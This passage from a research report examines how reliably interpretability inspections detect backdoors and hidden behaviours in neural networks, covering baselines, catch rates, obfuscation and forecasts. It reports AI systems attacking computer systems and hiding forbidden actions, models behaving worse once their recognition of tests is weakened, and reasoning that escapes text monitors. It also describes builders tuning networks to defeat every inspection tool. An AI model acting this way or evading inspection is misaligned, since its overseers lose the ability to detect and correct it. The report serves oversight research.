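| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise centred on 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
| Add random noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

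These experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to support it, because each change has the same kind of effect on a network that works differently. Proofs, by contrast, can strongly support an explanation if they establish a high accuracy, but a proved accuracy of 0% might only mean that the proof was clumsy. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been too pessimistic in places when they translated the coset account into a proof.

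### Finding something in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of places tested. If each place has a 5% chance of seeming to respond by accident, 10,000 places will produce about 500 false responses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with a language model with random weights. Several components of its activations seemed related to whether a film review was positive.

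In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model wrote a description of each feature, based on texts that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict which words in other texts activate the feature. The score is the AUROC of these predictions.

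On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the original, but on the largest, their scores overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

The overlap probably arises because many features respond to a single word. Even a random network turns the word "file" into much the same pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it, and "responds to the word file" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each feature, which distinguishes the original model from the randomized ones where the usual score does not. In the original model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the randomized models they still responded to only one or a few.

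People in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* were mostly unworried. They pointed out that Anthropic had tried sparse autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023 and had also found many single-word features, but could make little sense of the rest. Several commenters blamed the scoring method instead of the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues largely agree, since they claim only that a high average score doesn't show that the features are interesting. This is still a serious problem for an inspector who has only such scores to go by.

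Having many features to choose from can also inflate scores. In one common test, researchers pick the single feature that best predicts some property of a text, such as its language or topic. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random directions scored 0.70 on this test at one setting, the same as fully trained ones. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any property by luck, just as some places in the salmon's brain did.

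A randomized network is a good comparison for testing whether training produced some structure. It is too easy a comparison for testing whether a network has a backdoor, because a detector might only be distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one. The right comparison for a backdoor test is a clean network with a similar history. Other useful controls include shuffling the weights within each matrix, as Goworek and colleagues did, and reordering the outputs, as Ahmed did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a few comparisons are enough for a basic test. If a network scores higher than all of 20 randomized copies, the chance that this is luck is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

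### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an inspector looks for hidden behaviour and finds none. The network may be clean, or the inspector may have missed something. How much the report should reassure anyone depends on the catch rate, the share of hidden behaviours that this kind of inspection finds. If p is the probability of a hidden behaviour before the inspection and c is the catch rate, and there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

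P(hidden behaviour | clean report) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 networks have a hidden behaviour, so p is 10%. An inspection that catches 90% of cases misses 10. It gives a clean report on those 10 and on the 900 networks without the behaviour, so the remaining risk is 10/910, or about 1.1%. If it catches only 20% of cases, it misses 80, and the remaining risk is 80/980, or about 8.2%.

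| Catch rate | Hidden behaviours missed | Clean reports | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |

The clean reports may be worded identically in every row. False alarms barely change the risk that remains after a clean report. If the inspection with a 90% catch rate also flags 20% of the networks that have no problem, that risk is 1.4% instead of 1.1%.

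Nobody knows the catch rate for real hidden behaviours. Calculating it would require a representative collection of models with hidden behaviours, including those that every inspection so far has missed. Catch rates for planted behaviours vary widely. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 22% on the hardest models, while the best tool reached 87% on the easiest ones. Using these figures as catch rates in the formula leaves a risk of 8.0% and 1.4% respectively. Even these rates are generous, because the AuditBench agents knew there was something to find. Catch rates can also be much lower for unfamiliar attacks, as Kabra and colleagues found with hand-made detectors.

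Small trials add to the uncertainty. If an inspector finds nine of ten planted behaviours, the usual 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Even if the planted behaviours were perfectly realistic, the remaining risk could range from nearly 5% to well under 0.1%.

Repeating an inspection helps only if the repeat can catch what the first one missed. Ten independent inspections that each catch 20% of cases would together catch about 89%. But ten runs of the same method tend to miss the same cases, so together they could still catch close to 20%.

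### What an inspector should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, how uncertain they are, what they compared their result with, and which other explanations remain possible. An inspection that is supposed to reassure someone should also come with evidence about its catch rate. A credible report would therefore include:

- The exact question, the kind of access and the effort spent. "We found no backdoor" means little unless readers know which kinds of trigger the inspector looked for, and whether the inspector could run the network.
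- The results of the same procedure on planted cases, with clean networks mixed in and the inspector unaware of which is which. The report should give the catch rate for each kind of secret, the false-alarm rate and the number of networks.
- The results of the same procedure on a randomized, shuffled or clean network, and the score that someone could get without looking at the weights.
- The predictions that the inspector wrote down before testing them, including those that failed.
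- How much of the network's behaviour the explanation fails to account for, and any other explanations that fit as well. If several fit, the report should give all of them.

Randomizing part of a network takes almost no computation, and an inspector can reuse stored activations to estimate the uncertainty. Planted cases take more work because someone has to make them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in interpretability so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its answer to the objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper doesn't apply its statistical standards to exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. Much of the work on reading weights is still exploratory, including several language-model experiments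 from late 2026 that included only a few attempts at a task.

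## Can the result of an inspection be predicted before it is made?

The result of an inspection can be predicted only roughly, and mainly for networks that resemble ones people have already inspected with the same tools. Otherwise a forecaster has to guess how obfuscated the network is, how much work the inspection will take and how good the tools will be by then, and each guess can be far off.

### Obfuscation shows only during the attempt

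A quick look at the weights can show whether a network was constructed by hand or trained, but it is a poor guide to how hard a particular question about the network will be to answer. Counting the nonzero weights, for instance, is enough to tell Astra's hand-written Breakout network from a trained one. The Jane Street puzzle was obviously a constructed network, but its trigger still took days to find. Its solver found out how obfuscated the network was only by trying methods and seeing which worked.

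Specialists disagree even about ordinary language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements on a Qwen language model that support Cammarata's claim that most units are readable. This model uses only a few groups of units for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in those groups and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each unit adds to the output instead of what activates it. They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

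The estimate of how readable these models are changed even though their weights did not. If the new estimate is right, anyone who used superposition to forecast an inspection in 2024 was too pessimistic. But it may not be right for every input. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Unusual inputs like these matter a lot to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

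### When the builder expects an inspection

A builder who expects an inspection can choose how obfuscated the network will be. WEBench tested a mild form of obfuscation in the task where Astra had to merge two classifiers with many idle units. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made one version without obfuscation and three in which they trained the idle units, with increasing strength, to respond to artificial images. Astra passed 10 of 10 attempts on the first version, then 7, 3 and 2 of 10 as the training got stronger. The training did little to hinder the two short programs that used only the weights.

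A builder can also run every published tool on a network and keep adjusting the network until the tools all fail. An inspector's past success rate is then misleading, because it comes from networks whose builders weren't trying to beat the inspector's tool. Keeping some tools secret would help, since a builder couldn't test against them.

The inspector's one advantage is that the weights stay the same after release while the tools improve, so a disguise has to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet. Indistinguishability obfuscation would do that if its assumptions hold, but it currently takes far too much computation to use on a language model. A disguise that takes little computation may last only a year or two. However, an auditor who has to approve a model before release can't wait for better tools.

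### The cost of a missing idea

It is hard to estimate how much work an inspection will take when it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Astra failed all ten attempts to combine pairs of dog and cat breeds, then passed eight of ten after the researchers added one fact to the task. Before that, nobody could have known from the ten failures whether adding one sentence would be enough or the solution was out of reach.

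It isn't clear that a higher reply limit would have helped. Astra could send up to 90 replies per attempt, but half of all attempts used nine or fewer. Language models that reviewed 235 of Astra's failures attributed 62 at least partly to a missing idea and 146 to an answer chosen on weak evidence.

Experience with a very similar task can also mislead. In 13 of WEBench's 56 task families, Astra failed more than half of the instances of at least one task. In eight of those 13, it passed most instances of another version of the same task. The versions sometimes differed only slightly, for example in the rank of a compressed layer (24 instead of 32) or in the pass mark (70% instead of 65%).

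### An illustration with made-up numbers

A simple formula shows how much these uncertainties matter. It is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a finding, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real inspection. Suppose the inspection succeeds when someone finds one key step. Let k be the effort multiplied by the efficiency of the tools, and let o be the obfuscation. If the inspector is equally likely to find the step at any moment, at an average rate of 1/o per unit of k, then

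P(success) = 1 − exp(−k/o)

| Obfuscation o | Chance of success, k = 10 | Chance of success, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |

With k = 10, the predicted result ranges almost all the way from failure to success depending on obfuscation alone. Someone who considers the three obfuscation values equally likely would forecast the average, about 58%. That forecast is fair but doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on the inspection.

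If the inspector does the work and finds nothing, the lowest value of o is practically ruled out, because at that value the inspection would almost certainly have succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the probability that o is 100 rises from 33% to 71%, and the chance that another 10 units of k will succeed is only 25%. The inspector therefore learns something about the obfuscation from the failed attempt, but only after doing the work.

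Making the tools ten times as efficient has the same effect as cutting the obfuscation to a tenth. A builder who wants to hold the inspector's chance of success at 10% needs to keep o at about 9.5 times k, which means increasing o in proportion to every improvement in the tools.

The formula leaves out partial progress and the wrong answers that inspectors sometimes settle on. The degree of obfuscation also varies by tool, as the two short programs in WEBench demonstrate.

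### How fast the tools have changed

Goworek and colleagues gave the MIT group's weight-reading tests to several generations of language models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, so it was mostly guessing. Opus 5, from July 2026, was right in 28 of 29 cases. Among open models, Kimi-K3 named the right game in 6 of 12 runs and its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in 11 of 12. If an auditor had tested Opus 4.5 and concluded that language models can't read weights, that conclusion would have been out of date within a year.

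Researchers at MIT first reported this ability in November 2026; the developers had not announced it. Opus 5 could probably have passed the tests in July if anyone had run them. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the ability emerged as a side effect of training for other things, such as long coding tasks. For indirect evidence, they sent the same twelve texts to several models and compared their token counts. The counts were identical across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and also across Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. A new base model often splits text into tokens differently, so the gains may have come from training the same base models further. The researchers point out that this isn't proof, since a developer can keep the old way of splitting text for a new base model.

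There may have been an early sign that models would learn to write weights. Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks it wrote for the game scored only about 31. One generation later, Astra's networks averaged 457. Models could therefore express a good strategy as code before they could express it as weights. A similar sign for reading weights would help forecasters, but one pattern noticed afterwards is weak evidence that the next ability will arrive the same way.

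WEBench provides a comparison over an even shorter period. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took ten tasks, one for each kind of operation, and picked the three instances of each task on which Astra had done worst. They gave these 30 instances to seven other models.

| Model | All 30 instances | 9 with constructed weights | 15 tested on unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 29 | 9 | 14 |
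| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Three open models passed at most six instances each. The original Astra, released in September 2026, failed 17 instances. By November, its successor could solve 16 of them.

Some of this jump comes from how the researchers chose the instances. Astra was probably unlucky on some of the ones where it did worst, and might have done better on a second try. It had passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks. But a model with a true pass rate of 59% would pass at least 29 of 30 independent instances only about three times in a million, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smaller gaps between the other models mean much less, because the models ran with different software and settings, and Claude Fable 5.2 had helped write the tasks.

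The comparison also doesn't test reading alone, because the models could write code and run the networks, and many tasks involved changing a network. Future scores may also exaggerate progress, because the MIT group's networks and logs are now public and newer models may have seen them in training. Measuring progress from one generation of models to the next requires new networks each time.

### What people predicted, and where things stand

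The best-known target comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set the goal that interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Recent progress in tracing circuits encouraged him. He also thought that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that people shouldn't deploy it without understanding how it works. That concern explains why he wanted the goal met soon, but it doesn't make success more likely.

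Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave a more pessimistic forecast in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In a later interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that networks had turned out to be too complicated and messy for the robust guarantees some people hoped for. He still expected partial understanding to be useful. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises this as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

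Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the whole approach that May, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also pointed to years of effort with few practical results. They recommended studying larger patterns of activity instead of starting from single units and circuits.

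*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team changed course. The team was disappointed by the progress towards full reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Besides superposition and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, it named two obstacles. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models also now work through many steps and use outside tools, so an explanation of a single forward pass covers less of what they do.

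The team also expected one of its own tools, classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features, to cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but this mostly turned out to be false. A very simple method had worked well at Anthropic. To weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, researchers there subtracted the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concluded that useful results don't require anything like a complete understanding.

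Reactions to the change differed. Hendrycks commented that he found the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter worried that asking for useful results within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time and investment, and recommends treating it as one bet among several.

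Anthropic's team, which explained its shift in December 2026, now focuses more on getting results immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

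Amodei's goal isn't due yet, and it is hard to say how close researchers are to it because nobody knows what share of real problems an inspection catches. Nanda's doubt about guarantees has held up so far, since researchers have proofs only for tiny networks and narrow claims. The two forecasts are compatible, because interpretability could come to detect most ordinary problems and still miss deception, especially if a model has learned to hide it. The evidence on Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique is mixed. No one has produced a short explanation of a whole language model, but agents can now do some of the detailed work that made such explanations slow to produce, which weakens the argument from past results.

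### Experiments that would make prediction possible

Difficulty ladders are one way to improve forecasts. WEBench has them for 47 families of tasks, each made harder in small steps by changing one thing at a time. On constructed weights, Astra's pass rate stayed at 100% at every level. On trained weights, it fell from 100% on the easiest level to 84% on the hardest when the answer didn't depend on unseen data, and from 78% to 55% when it did. Curves like these could support a forecast for a new network if we know where on the ladder it belongs. That is easy to find when the difficulty comes from something like the rank of a layer, but not when it comes from a disguise the builder has kept secret. Each new model also needs its own curve.

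Blind trials test the inspector and the tools together. DeepMind's team recommends games with planted goals as a measure of progress, because an inspector who doesn't know the answer can't mistake a plausible story for a discovery. Organisers could also test prediction by asking each inspector to write down the chance of success before starting, and then checking whether inspections given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time.

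Even a small trial can narrow the range. In the formula above with k = 10, six successes in ten inspections suggest an obfuscation of about 11, and one success in ten suggests about 95. These estimates apply to a new network only if it resembles those in the trial. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a summary of research, warns that the origin of a planted goal may be easier to find than the origin of a real one.

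Scaling curves would help with models that are too large or too new for a trial. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) studied 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many units each model needs per token to keep the rise in its loss within 2.9%, the figure from the study by Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

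These two trends lead to opposite forecasts. Larger models should be easier to read if the effort of an inspection depends on the share of units that matter, but harder if it depends on how many units someone has to examine. To find out which forecast is right, researchers would have to plant the same secret in models of several sizes and measure the work needed to find it in each.
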